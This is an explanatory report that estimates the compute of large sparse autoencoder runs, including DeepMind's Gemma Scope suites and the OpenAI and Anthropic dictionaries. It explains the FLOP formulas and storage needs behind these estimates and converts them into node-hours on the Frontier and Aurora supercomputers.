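# Compute budgets of large sparse autoencoder runs and the capacity of exascale supercomputers

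## What does a large sparse autoencoder run consist of, and how is its cost counted?

A sparse autoencoder is a small but very wide neural network that researchers train on a language model's internal signals to read what the model represents as it processes text. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind trained the best-known large ones, on Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 and the Gemma family respectively. Researchers elsewhere rarely have that much computing power of their own. In the United States, the largest machines they can apply to use are two government supercomputers, Frontier at Oak Ridge National Laboratory and Aurora at Argonne National Laboratory. Both are exascale, meaning they can perform at least 10¹⁸ 64-bit arithmetic operations a second.

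It is hard to look up how much of Frontier or Aurora a large autoencoder run would take, because autoencoder researchers and supercomputing centers count compute in different units. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) reports that DeepMind's first suite of autoencoders used over 20% of the compute that trained GPT-3, while Google DeepMind (2024) gives the figure for the same suite as about 15% of the training compute of Gemma 2 9B, one of the models under study. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's largest run had 16 million latents (dictionary entries) and used 40 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). It plots compute as a fraction of GPT-4's pretraining compute, which OpenAI has never published. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) gives the sizes of Anthropic's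 dictionaries but not the size of the language model.

Supercomputer centres allocate time in node-hours. INCITE, the main programme through which scientists get time on the two machines, expects to award most projects between 500,000 and 2 million node-hours for 2027. It awards up to 60% of the available node-hours, according to the *INCITE 2027 Call for Proposals* (2026) from OLCF, the Oak Ridge centre that runs Frontier. Smaller projects can ask for discretionary time on Frontier. OLCF's *New to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility?* gives 15,000 to 20,000 node-hours as a typical award.

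We can convert between these units by counting arithmetic operations. Labs have published few such counts, so most must be calculated from formulas. A figure is labeled "derived" if we calculated it from a formula and stated inputs and no source published it.

### What the autoencoder does

A language model splits text into tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. At each place in the stack, it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. The vector's width, d, is 768 in the small model GPT-2 and several thousand in larger ones. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP block, which works on each token separately. Both add their output to a running total, the residual stream, which carries information from earlier layers to later ones. Lieberum and colleagues recorded activations at three sites in each layer: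 the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream after the MLP.

Each number in the activation of an MLP's inner layer is the output of one neuron, but Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found it unpromising to interpret these numbers one at a time. In the one-layer model they studied, a single neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They explained this with the superposition hypothesis, under which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, or combination of neurons. This would work because only a few concepts are present at any moment. If that is right, researchers can read an activation by finding the directions. They could then check whether a given concept is active, or change its strength and see what the model does. One direction that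 Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet represented the Golden Gate Bridge. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder had trained only on text.

The autoencoder looks for those directions by taking an activation apart and putting it back together. Write x for the activation, M for the number of latents, W₁ for a matrix with M rows and d columns, and W₂ for a matrix with d rows and M columns. Then:

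- The encoder computes z = W₁x + b, which gives every latent a score.
- A sparsity rule turns z into f by setting nearly all of the scores to zero.
- The decoder computes x̂ = W₂f + c, a sum of the few columns of W₂ whose latents are still active. Each column is one direction in the dictionary.
- The reconstruction loss, ‖x − x̂‖², measures how far the rebuilt activation is from the original. Training adjusts W₁, W₂ and the offsets b and c to make it small.

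The labs differ mainly in the sparsity rule. Bricken and colleagues and Templeton and colleagues set negative scores to zero and added a loss penalty that grows with the size of the remaining scores. Gao and colleagues kept only the k largest scores, a rule known as TopK, which fixes the number of active latents in advance. Lieberum and colleagues gave each latent its own threshold and penalized the number of latents that exceeded their thresholds, a rule known as JumpReLU. All of these rules produce very sparse results. In Anthropic's largest dictionary, fewer than 300 of the 33,554,432 latents were active on an average token.

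This sparsity alone does not reduce the compute a run uses, because ordinary matrix multiplication computes every product, including those with zeros. The total is called the run's dense compute. Sparse kernels, which are GPU code that skips the zeros, can avoid most of it.

### Two jobs, one of them reusable

A run consists of two jobs, activation extraction and then autoencoder training. In activation extraction, the language model processes text while a program records its activations. The autoencoder then trains on these recorded activations.

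In a small-scale example, Bricken and colleagues first ran their model over 40 million passages and kept the activations of 250 tokens from each, which gave them 10 billion vectors. They shuffled these so that each training batch drew on many different passages. They then trained the autoencoder for 1 million steps of 8,192 vectors each, a little over 8 billion vectors in all, using none more than once.

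A given model produces the same activations on a given text whether the autoencoder has sixteen thousand latents or a million, and whatever its sparsity rule. A team can therefore extract the activations once, store them and train many autoencoders on them. DeepMind did this on a large scale, saving about 20 pebibytes (a pebibyte is roughly 1.13 × 10¹⁵ bytes). Lieberum and colleagues estimate that keeping activations on disk for 10 to 100 days is typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them. They also had many training jobs draw batches from shared servers, so that one read from disk could feed several autoencoders.

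Training a single autoencoder on Gemma 2 9B from stored activations required reading more than 1 gibibyte per second from disk to avoid waiting for data. Lieberum and colleagues concede that a team whose disks are too small or too slow should generate activations during training instead. The same applies to a team that already knows exactly which autoencoders it wants, because it can train them all in a single pass through the text.

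### FLOP, number formats and node-hours

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, an addition or a multiplication. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a processor performs per second, and manufacturers quote a peak rate for each number format the processor supports.

The format determines how many bits the machine uses for each number. FP64 uses 64 bits, or 8 bytes, and is the usual choice for physical simulation, where rounding errors can build up over a long calculation. FP32 uses 32 bits, and BF16 uses 16. Fewer bits mean less precision, but also faster arithmetic on most modern processors and less data to move. Neural networks tolerate the lower precision fairly well. OLCF's *Frontier User Guide* recommends BF16 for machine learning over FP16, the other common 16-bit format, because Frontier's processors round the tiniest FP16 values to zero, which can keep a model from converging.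 The format also affects storage. DeepMind kept its activations in 32-bit form, at 4 bytes per number, and BF16 would have halved the disk space.

No real program runs at the peak rate, because processors spend some of their time waiting for data from memory, for other processors and for disks. Utilization is the share of the peak rate that goes into useful arithmetic. Lieberum and colleagues reported a utilization of about 50.8% in one example of autoencoder training.

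A node is one of the thousands of computers that make up a supercomputer. On Frontier, each node has one 64-core central processor and four AMD accelerators. Each accelerator appears to software as two GPUs, so the node has eight. A node-hour is one whole node for one hour. Argonne LCRC, a smaller computing centre at the same laboratory as Aurora, defines the charge as the number of nodes multiplied by the hours of use. NERSC, the Department of Energy's computing centre in Berkeley, gives an example in *Resource Usage* of a job that uses 100 nodes for five hours and is charged 500 node-hours. NERSC charges for the nodes that its scheduler reserves, so a node waiting for data is charged at the same rate as a busy one.

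Put together, these give the conversion. For a run of C FLOP on nodes with a peak of P FLOP/s each, at utilization u,

node-hours = C ÷ (P × u × 3,600).

P has to be the peak for the number format that the program really uses. C comes from the two formulas that follow.

### The cost of extraction

Nearly all of a language model's arithmetic is matrix multiplication, in which each weight multiplies one incoming number and the processor adds the product to a running sum. That is two FLOP per weight per token. With N weights and T tokens, the forward pass (the ordinary computation from input to output) costs about

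extraction = 2 × N × T.

*All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the textbook *How To Scale Your Model* with authors from Google DeepMind, derives this count from the shapes of the matrices, and EleutherAI's *Transformer Math* gives the same figure. Both add 4 × N × T for the backward pass, which computes how to change each weight during training. Extraction changes no weights, so it skips the backward pass. Collecting a model's activations over ten billion tokens therefore takes a third of the compute needed to train it on the same tokens.

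In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many parallel blocks of weights, so N counts only the weights active for one token and can be far below the model's total size. The forward pass can also stop after the last layer to be recorded. Templeton and colleagues recorded halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, and Gao and colleagues recorded five-sixths of the way through GPT-4. Stopping there would save roughly half of the extraction compute for Claude 3 Sonnet and a sixth for GPT-4 (derived, assuming layers of equal size).

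The formula leaves out the compute that attention uses to compare tokens with one another, which grows with the length of the passage. For a model of typical proportions, How To Scale Your Model gives the ratio of this compute to all the rest as the passage length divided by 8d. For passages of 1,024 tokens and a width d of 4,096, the ratio is about 3% (derived), which is small compared with the other uncertainties.

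T can also differ between the two jobs. Bricken and colleagues ran whole passages through the model and kept a sample of the tokens, so they extracted from more tokens than they trained on. A team that reuses its data trains on more tokens than it extracts from. For one of their comparison runs on GPT-2, Gao and colleagues went through 6.4 billion tokens eight times.

### The cost of training

The autoencoder has only two large matrices, W₁ and W₂, with d × M weights each. For each matrix, a training step computes three matrix products of the same size, one in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. The backward pass carries the output error back through the network. One of its products shows how the loss depends on the matrix's weights, so that training can adjust them. The other shows how the loss depends on the matrix's input, so that the calculation can continue to earlier parts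 of the network.

| Matrix product | What it computes | FLOP per token |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder, forward | the scores of all latents | 2dM |
| Decoder, forward | the rebuilt activation | 2dM |
| Decoder weights, backward | how to change W₂ | 2dM |
| Latents, backward | how the loss depends on each latent | 2dM |
| Encoder weights, backward | how to change W₁ | 2dM |
| Encoder input, backward | how the loss depends on x | 2dM |

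Six products of 2dM make

dense training = 12 × d × M × T.

Gao and colleagues also arrive at six. They list the operations that their sparse kernels speed up and say that the theoretical gain is up to sixfold, because only the encoder's forward product must stay dense. The formula also fits Templeton and colleagues' remark that compute scales with the number of latents times the number of training steps when the input width is fixed.

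The last of the six products in the table, the gradient to the input, may not need to be counted in full. The activation x is data, so training doesn't adjust it. The gradient matters only because many autoencoders subtract a learned offset from x before the encoder, and training has to adjust that offset. The offset is the same for every token, so Gao and colleagues add up the gradients over the whole batch first and then multiply by the encoder weights once, instead of once per token. With batches of thousands of tokens, the sixth product then takes almost no compute, and the formula becomes 10 × d × M × T.

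Whether a run computes five or six matrix products depends on its code, and five take 17% less compute than six. Lieberum and colleagues at DeepMind processed a batch for an autoencoder with 131,072 latents in 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips, and reported 50.8% utilization. Assuming their usual batch of 4,096 activations, a width of 3,584 for Gemma 2 9B, and Google's listed peak of 123 × 10¹² FLOP/s per chip, utilization would be roughly 52% with six products and 43% with five (derived). DeepMind therefore seems to have counted six, and the six-product formula, 12 × d × M × T, is the safer default.

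The matrix products account for nearly all the FLOPs in a training step. They need thousands of operations per latent, while the sparsity rule and the offsets need only a few. The optimizer updates each weight once per batch, so at 4,096 tokens per batch it adds well under 1% to the FLOP count.

An autoencoder has 2 × d × M weights, so its dense training compute is 6 FLOP per weight per token, the same as for a language model. This explains an early worry in Bricken and colleagues. They imagined a dictionary 100 times as wide as an MLP layer of 10,000 neurons, which would have about 20 billion weights, and thought it plausible that training it could take more compute than training the original model had. Whether it would depends on the number of training tokens, T. Autoencoders have so far trained on billions or tens of billions of tokens, while large language models train on trillions.

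### A worked example

Take an activation width of 4,096, a dictionary of 2²⁰ latents (1,048,576) and 10 billion tokens. Dense training costs

12 × 4,096 × 1,048,576 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 5.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP,

or 4.3 × 10²⁰ without the gradient to the input (both derived). The autoencoder has 8.6 billion weights, which take up 34 gigabytes in FP32.

How To Scale Your Model has an exercise about a model of the same width with 64 layers and about 16 billion parameters. Extraction from this model over the same 10 billion tokens takes 2 × 16 × 10⁹ × 10¹⁰ = 3.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP (derived). Training the autoencoder takes a similar amount here. The two are equal when the dictionary has M = N ÷ 6d latents, about 650,000 for this model (derived). Extraction takes more compute than training one autoencoder below that width, and less above it.

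On a hypothetical node with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in the relevant format, the training figure converts to about 480 node-hours at 30% utilization and about 1,430 at 10% (derived). The FLOP count is the same in both cases, but the run at 10% uses about three times as much of the project's allocation.

### Layers, sites and sparsity settings

A single autoencoder covers one place in the model, so researchers who want to follow a computation from layer to layer need many. They usually train several at each place with different sparsity settings, because nobody knows in advance how many latents should be active. Training compute grows with the number of autoencoders. Extracting activations from more places takes no extra arithmetic, since one forward pass already runs through every layer, but the storage required grows with the number of places.

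The table applies this to the worked example, with 2²⁰ latents throughout, 32-bit storage and the same width at each site. All its figures are derived.

| Places and settings | Autoencoders | Extraction (FLOP) | Dense training (FLOP) | Disk space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One site in one layer | 1 | 3.2 × 10²⁰ | 5.2 × 10²⁰ | 164 terabytes |
| Three sites in one layer | 3 | 3.2 × 10²⁰ | 1.5 × 10²¹ | 490 terabytes |
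| Three sites in all 64 layers | 192 | 3.2 × 10²⁰ | 9.9 × 10²² | 31 petabytes |
| The same, with five sparsity settings | 960 | 3.2 × 10²⁰ | 4.9 × 10²³ | 31 petabytes |

Extraction is 38% of the arithmetic in the first row and less than 0.1% in the last. The extra sparsity settings in the last row need no more disk space, because all five autoencoders at a given place train on the same activations.

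No lab has published a suite like the one in the bottom row. DeepMind's first release, Gemma Scope, has more than 400 autoencoders, or over 2,000 counting sparsity levels, but most have far fewer than a million latents. Lieberum and colleagues trained dictionaries of 2²⁰ latents at only three layers in each of two models, and only on the residual stream. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) lists widths of about 16,000 and 256,000 latents for every layer, and a million for just four layers per model. Wider dictionaries also tend to be trained on more data. In the first Gemma Scope, the narrowest autoencoders trained on 4 billion tokens and the widest, with 64 times as many latents, on 16 billion, so the widest took 256 times the dense compute (derived).

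The choice of site affects compute through d, the width of the activations. Templeton and colleagues worked on the residual stream partly because it is narrower than the MLP layer, so the autoencoder needs less compute. The MLP's inner layer is typically four times as wide as the residual stream, so the same number of latents would need four times as much compute there.

Some newer autoencoders span several layers at once, and the simple multiplication does not work for them. In one kind that McDougall and colleagues trained, each latent takes its input from one layer and helps to rebuild that layer and all the later ones in the set. With M latents at each of four layers, the encoder has four blocks of d × M weights, the same as four separate autoencoders, but the decoder has ten blocks instead of four. The dense compute is 1.75 times that of the separate autoencoders, and for a set of 40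 layers it would be nearly 11 times as high (derived). It grows with the square of the number of layers, but DeepMind used sparse kernels to make the growth roughly linear.

Failed and exploratory runs add to this compute, and an estimate based only on the released autoencoders leaves them out. Templeton and colleagues swept over dictionary sizes and training lengths before their large runs, then over learning rates. DeepMind stored its activations partly so that it could retrain autoencoders at will.

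## What did Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2 cost?

DeepMind has released two suites of autoencoders, Gemma Scope in July 2024 and Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025. It published both a compute total and a full list of what it trained for Gemma Scope, so we can check one against the other. It published only the list for Gemma Scope 2, so we have to estimate the compute.

### What the first suite contains

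Lieberum and colleagues worked mainly on two small models, Gemma 2 2B with 26 layers and Gemma 2 9B with 42. They trained autoencoders at all three sites in every layer, using two widths per model: 16,384 and 65,536 latents for the 2B model, and 16,384 and 131,072 for the 9B. That comes to 408 autoencoders, not counting different sparsity settings (derived), which matches the "more than 400" in the main release.

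The rest of the suite covers the models less evenly. It has autoencoders with 1,048,576 latents at three layers of each model, and a series of intermediate widths at one middle layer of each, for studying how latents split into more specialized ones as the autoencoder gets wider. Three layers each of Gemma 2 27B and the chat-tuned 9B model also have autoencoders. Every layer of the 2B model has a transcoder, which is similar to an autoencoder but predicts an MLP block's output from its input.

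### Two reported budgets

DeepMind described Gemma Scope's compute as over 20% of GPT-3's and as about 15% of Gemma 2 9B's, which are nearly the same amount.

OpenAI's *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that training the largest GPT-3 model took 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, which is 6 FLOP per parameter per token multiplied by 174.6 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. A fifth of that is 6.3 × 10²² FLOP (derived).

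We have to do the same multiplication ourselves for Gemma 2 9B. The model's technical report, *Gemma 2* (Gemma Team, 2024), gives 9.24 billion parameters, including the embeddings, and 8 trillion training tokens. Training therefore took about 4.4 × 10²³ FLOP, and 15% of that is 6.7 × 10²² (both derived). This is 21% of GPT-3's compute, so the "over 20%" and "about 15%" figures are consistent.

Lieberum and colleagues note in the announcement that the 15% excludes the compute for generating distillation labels, the probabilities from a larger model that Gemma 2 9B was trained to match. If the larger model was Gemma 2 27B, as the Gemma Team's description suggests, running it over 8 trillion tokens took another 4.4 × 10²³ FLOP (derived). In that case, including the labels would double the compute for the 9B model and cut the autoencoders' share to about 8%.

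### Rebuilding the total

The dense formula, 12 × d × M × T, applies to every entry in DeepMind's list. The activation width d is 2,304 for the 2B model, 3,584 for the 9B and 4,608 for the 27B, except at the attention site. There, DeepMind recorded the outputs of the attention heads joined end to end, before the layer mixes them, so d is 2,048 for the 2B model and 4,096 for the 9B. The table counts one sparsity setting for each autoencoder, and all its FLOP figures and shares are derived.

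| Part of the suite | Autoencoders | Tokens each | Dense training (FLOP) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9B, every layer and site, 131,072 latents | 126 | 8 billion | 6.0 × 10²¹ | 50% |
| 9B, three layers, 1,048,576 latents | 3 | 16 billion | 2.2 × 10²¹ | 18% |
| 2B, three layers, 1,048,576 latents | 3 | 16 billion | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 12% |
| 2B, every layer and site, 65,536 latents | 78 | 8 billion | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 9% |
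| Both models, every layer and site, 16,384 latents, with the transcoders | 230 | 4 billion | 0.6 × 10²¹ | 5% |
| Intermediate widths, 27B and chat-tuned 9B | 17 | 4 or 8 billion | 0.8 × 10²¹ | 7% |
| Total | 457 | | 1.2 × 10²² | 100% |

Half of the compute went into the 131,072-latent dictionaries at every layer and site of the 9B model. The six dictionaries with a million latents took another 30%. The 230 narrowest dictionaries, half of the suite by number, took 5%.

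The total for one setting is about a fifth of the reported budget, and the sparsity settings should account for most of the difference. DeepMind released over 2,000 autoencoders, or about 4.4 settings for each of the 457 (derived). The number of settings varies by location. Google's *gemma-scope-2b-pt-res* repository holds the residual-stream autoencoders for the 2B model. For layer 2 and 16,384 latents, it has folders labeled with averages of 13, 24, 53, 141, 142 and 304 active latents, which makes six settings, or five if 141 and 142 count as one.

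With 4.4 settings throughout, the total is 5.3 × 10²² FLOP, and with five it is 6.0 × 10²² (derived). Both are close to the reported 6.3 to 6.7 × 10²². I don't think the remaining gap matters much, because the autoencoders that took the most compute may have had more settings than average, and the formula is uncertain by 17%, depending on whether the code computes the full gradient to the input.

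Given this match, DeepMind's budget probably counts the arithmetic its programs needed, rather than the time its chips were occupied multiplied by their peak rate. If it were the latter, then at about 50% utilization a budget of 6.3 × 10²² would include only 3.2 × 10²² FLOP of useful work, and the released autoencoders needed more than that. If so, exploratory runs were either a small part of the budget or not included.

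### Extraction and storage

Extraction added only about 9.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 1.5% of the reported budget (derived), from running the 2B and 9B models over 16 billion tokens each and the 27B and chat-tuned 9B models over 8 billion each. This figure excludes comparisons between tokens within a passage, which would add only a few percent to it because the passages were 1,024 tokens long, according to the published version by Lieberum and colleagues.

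Gemma 2 27B accounts for 45% of that extraction compute, although DeepMind trained autoencoders at only three places in it. For one sparsity setting, extraction from the 27B model took about 2.5 times as much compute as training its three autoencoders (derived).

The storage total can be recalculated in the same way. At 4 bytes per number, 8 billion activations from one 3,584-wide site need 104 tebibytes (derived), and Lieberum and colleagues give about 100. All the sites in the 2B and 9B models need 18.4 pebibytes. Adding the longer runs, the 27B model and the chat-tuned model raises this to 19.6 (both derived), close to the reported total of about 20. The storage calculation uses token counts and widths directly, so this match is good evidence that the inputs to the compute calculation are right too.

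### The 45-millisecond step

DeepMind published only one timing, 45 milliseconds for a one-batch training step of a 131,072-latent autoencoder on eight TPUv3 chips. At that speed, a run of 8 billion tokens, or about 1.95 million steps, would take 24 hours, or about 195 chip-hours (derived). At the 50.8% utilization DeepMind reported for this step, the whole reported budget would take about 280,000 TPUv3 chip-hours, or 11 to 12 days on a full pod of 1,024 chips (derived). These totals give only a sense of scale, because DeepMind trained many of the widest autoencoders on the newer TPUv5p.

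Lieberum and colleagues used 32-bit precision in all their experiments, but the peak of 123 × 10¹² FLOP/s per chip in Google Cloud's *TPU v3* documentation is for BF16. Multiplying 32-bit numbers accurately on BF16 hardware requires splitting each number into parts and making at least three passes, which would hold utilization below about a third. A run at 50.8% utilization therefore almost certainly rounded the inputs of its matrix products to BF16 and kept 32 bits for storing weights and activations. If the run were rebuilt on another machine, the relevant comparison would be with that machine's BF16 peak, not its FP32 peak.

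### What Gemma Scope 2 added

Gemma Scope 2 covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, each in a base and a chat-tuned version. According to the announcement by McDougall and colleagues, DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data for it and trained over 1 trillion parameters. This is nearly five times as much stored data as for Gemma Scope (derived).

For every layer of every model, McDougall and colleagues list autoencoders at the same three sites as before, in two sizes (about 16,000 and 256,000 latents) and at two sparsity settings. They also list transcoders for every layer, with and without a skip connection. The skip connection is a linear map from input to output, so the latents don't have to model the simple part of the MLP's computation. At four depths in each model, they list a wider sweep with three sparsity settings and, on the residual stream,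 up to a million latents. This makes about 4,700 single-layer networks for the base models (derived), and each has a counterpart fine-tuned for the chat version.

DeepMind also switched to a Matryoshka loss, which requires the first few latents in the dictionary to give a passable reconstruction on their own, then a larger group that includes them, and so on up to the full dictionary. This should barely change the compute needed, because each smaller reconstruction is a partial sum of the full one.

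Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends about 262,000 latents and medium sparsity for most users, and the 16,000-latent transcoders for tracing computations in the bigger models. DeepMind therefore doesn't expect most people to need the widest dictionaries. The post also says the team had already deprioritized fundamental research on autoencoders and released the suite mainly as a tool for others.

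### Why multi-layer autoencoders are expensive

Single-layer autoencoders can miss a concept that the model builds up over several layers, or learn it separately at each layer. Gemma Scope 2 includes two kinds of network meant to address this. A crosscoder reconstructs the residual stream at several layers at once, and DeepMind trained crosscoders on four layers of every model. A cross-layer transcoder predicts the MLP outputs of all layers from the MLP inputs, and DeepMind trained these only for the 270M and 1B models.

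In both, a latent reads from one layer and writes to that layer and every later one, so a set of L layers needs L(L + 1) ÷ 2 blocks of decoder weights, against L for separate autoencoders with the same number of latents. The encoder has L blocks either way, so the ratio of dense compute is

multi-layer ÷ separate = (L + 3) ÷ 4.

This is 5.25 for the 18 layers of the 270M model and 7.25 for the 26 layers of the 1B model, and it would be 16.25 for the 62 layers of the 27B model (all derived). The weights have to fit in memory, and their number grows in the same way. A cross-layer transcoder with 262,144 latents spread over all the layers of the 27B model would have about 46 billion weights, more than the model itself (derived).

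Sparse kernels remove most of the extra arithmetic, because McDougall and colleagues aimed for only 50 or 150 active latents per token in their multi-layer networks. Most of the remaining arithmetic is in the encoder, where it grows only in proportion to the number of layers. The kernels don't reduce the size of the decoder, so DeepMind split it across many chips.

It isn't clear how much the released networks benefited from this. McDougall and colleagues write in their introduction that a variant of OpenAI's sparse kernels kept the effective compute roughly linear in the number of layers. But in an appendix they write that the final release contains only JumpReLU networks, and that extending the kernels to JumpReLU brought no benefit at their scale. Both statements could be true, because the appendix also says that they typically trained multi-layer networks with BatchTopK, which fixes the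 number of active latents across a batch, and converted them to JumpReLU afterward. Fixing that number helps because the amount of data is then known when the code is compiled for the chip.

The saving in time is much smaller than the saving in FLOP. In *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), which fixes the number of active latents per token across all layers, sparse decoding made each training step 2.9 times faster, cutting computing time by 65% and communication between processors by 67%.

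DeepMind also shortened training by starting from finished single-layer networks. McDougall and colleagues went through the layers in order and copied the first latents from each, which the Matryoshka loss had made the most useful. Simple copying produced many duplicates, since neighboring layers often have latents for the same concept. So for each latent they chose, they ruled out its closest match in each later layer. They then started training with many latents active and lowered the target number over 50,000 steps, about 205 million tokens at the usual batch size (derived). The decoder weights stayed fairly close to their starting values, which suggests that much of the learning had already happened in the single-layer networks. McDougall and colleagues report that starting this way saved wall-clock time, but not how much.

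Training from scratch can be slow even for a small model. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a paper on a software library for cross-layer transcoders, reports a run on Llama-3.2-1B that took 17 hours and 35 minutes on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs and used only 307 million tokens. At the same speed, 8 billion tokens would take 19 days (derived).

### An estimate for Gemma Scope 2

Neither the technical paper nor the announcements give the total compute or the number of training tokens for Gemma Scope 2. McDougall and colleagues write that they largely kept the training method of the first release, so the estimate below assumes the same token counts: 4 billion for the narrowest dictionaries, 16 billion for those with a million latents and 8 billion for the rest.

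The layer counts and widths of the three smaller models come from *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), which builds on the same models. The approximate widths of the two larger models are their embedding parameter counts, listed in the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, 2025), divided by the vocabulary size of about 262,000. Their layer counts follow from the layers that DeepMind chose as the halfway point. The estimates assume that all three sites are equally wide. The table covers the single-layer networks for the base models, including every sparsity setting and both versions of each transcoder. All its FLOP figures are derived.

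| Gemma 3 model | Layers | Width d | Networks at every layer (FLOP) | Wider sweep at four layers (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 270M | 18 | 640 | 3.0 × 10²¹ | 2.8 × 10²¹ |
| 1B | 26 | 1,152 | 7.8 × 10²¹ | 5.0 × 10²¹ |
| 4B | 34 | 2,560 | 2.3 × 10²² | 1.1 × 10²² |
| 12B | 48 | about 3,860 | 4.8 × 10²² | 1.7 × 10²² |
| 27B | 62 | about 5,400 | 8.7 × 10²² | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Total | | | 1.7 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²² |

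Together these come to 2.3 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly half of it for the 27B model. Extracting activations from all five base models over 16 billion tokens would add 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than 1% of that total.

The listed widths of the multi-layer networks seem more likely to be total latents than latents per layer, because the widest cross-layer transcoders have about 512,000 latents, while the single-layer transcoders they could start from have no more than 256,000 at most layers. If the widths are totals, the multi-layer networks would take 1.7 × 10²² FLOP, even without sparse kernels or starting from single-layer transcoders (derived). If the widths are per layer, the same calculation gives about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, and the sparse kernels would make a large difference.

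The chat versions are the bigger unknown. DeepMind fine-tuned them from the base versions instead of training them from scratch, but didn't publish the length of the fine-tuning. If it was very short, the whole suite took about 2 × 10²³ FLOP. If it used as many tokens as the original training, the suite took about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, assuming the widths are totals. I estimate 2 to 5 × 10²³ FLOP, or three to eight times the compute of the first suite. That is roughly 10% to 20% of the compute used to train Gemma 3 27B on its 14 trillion tokens (derived).

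The storage figure somewhat supports the assumed token counts. Saving 8 billion tokens in 32-bit form at four places per layer (the three sites and the transcoder's input) would take about 83 petabytes (derived). The reported 110 petabytes could also hold the data for the longer runs and the chat data, but not several times as many tokens, unless DeepMind switched to a 16-bit format.

The published parameter count is less helpful for estimating compute, because DeepMind seems to have left out repeated sparsity settings in both releases. For Gemma Scope 2, it reported "over 1 trillion" parameters. The networks in the table have about 4.5 trillion, but counting only the autoencoders at every layer, with one sparsity setting each, gives 1.1 trillion (both derived). For the first release, DeepMind reported hundreds of billions of parameters. One setting of each autoencoder comes to about 220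 billion, while all 2,000 autoencoders would have about a trillion (derived). At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, training the published 1 trillion parameters on 8 billion tokens would take only 4.8 × 10²² FLOP, less than the reported budget of the first suite.

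## What can be worked out about the GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet runs?

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published the total compute used for its largest autoencoders, so we have to estimate it. OpenAI gave enough detail to estimate the training compute to within a factor of about two, once we decide whether to count multiplications by zero. Anthropic gave much less detail, and plausible estimates for its largest run differ by a factor of nearly 40. The table lists what Gao et al. (OpenAI) and Templeton et al. (Anthropic) reported.

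| | GPT-4 autoencoder | Claude 3 Sonnet autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
| First published | June 2024 | May 2024 |
| Published again | 2025, at the ICLR conference | May 2026, as a preprint |
| Latents | 16 million | 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 |
| Place in the model | Residual stream, five-sixths of the way through | Residual stream, halfway through |
| Training tokens | 40 billion | Not published |
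| Activation width | Not published | Not published |
| Size of the language model | Not published | Not published |
| Dead latents at the end | 7% | 2%, 35% and 65% |
| Total compute | Not published | Not published |

Templeton and colleagues say they left out Claude 3 Sonnet's size and removed the units from some plots because the model is proprietary for safety and competitive reasons.

### The dense compute of the GPT-4 autoencoder

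The formula for dense training, 12 × d × M × T, needs the width of GPT-4's activations. A reasonable middle guess is 12,288, the width of the largest GPT-3 model, and the table also includes 8,192 and 16,384. For the 16 million latents, the table uses 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, because OpenAI generally used powers of two for its dictionaries. The widths are assumptions, and the other columns are derived.

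| Assumed width d | Weights in the autoencoder | Dense training (FLOP) | With ideal sparse kernels (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 275 billion | 6.6 × 10²² | 1.1 × 10²² |
| 12,288 | 412 billion | 9.9 × 10²² | 1.6 × 10²² |
| 16,384 | 550 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ | 2.2 × 10²² |

The dense figures for a single autoencoder at one place in the model are one to two times the whole budget of the first Gemma Scope. OpenAI used sparse kernels, so the last column should be closer to the arithmetic its GPUs did.

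At any of these widths, the autoencoder has more weights than GPT-3. Training stores four numbers per weight: the weight itself, two running statistics for the optimizer, and a moving average of the weight, which Gao and colleagues kept in all their experiments. At the middle width and 32-bit precision, these take 6.6 terabytes (derived), far more than one GPU can hold. OpenAI split its largest autoencoder into 512 parts, each with 32,768 latents and about 13 gigabytes of this data (derived).

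The scores also take up a lot of memory. At 131,072 tokens, the batch size for most of OpenAI's experiments, the encoder produces 2.2 trillion scores per step. If one group of 512 GPUs handles the whole batch, each GPU has to hold 4.3 billion of them, or 8.6 gigabytes in a 16-bit format (derived).

Splitting the dictionary across GPUs makes the TopK rule harder to apply. The rule keeps the k highest scores in the entire dictionary, but each GPU holds only the scores of its own latents. The GPUs must therefore exchange their best candidates at every step, and OpenAI capped the number each could send. Large batches help because each GPU does more arithmetic per round of communication. OpenAI's batches were 32 times as large as DeepMind's, which had 4,096 tokens (derived). Gao and colleagues found that batch size hardly affected the final loss of autoencoders trained to convergence, the point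 where further training barely helps, but that it mattered a good deal for runs that stopped earlier.

The 16-million-latent run stopped before convergence, which takes more tokens for larger dictionaries. Gao and colleagues attribute this to compute constraints. The run's 40 billion tokens therefore reflect the compute OpenAI had available for it, and training to convergence would have taken more compute than the table gives.

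Even so, a much shorter run would have produced a considerably worse autoencoder. OpenAI tested whether individual latents matched known concepts, such as the language of a text or a person's occupation. The largest autoencoder's scores on these tests only started to improve at around 10 billion tokens, a quarter of the way through training, and kept improving for the rest of it.

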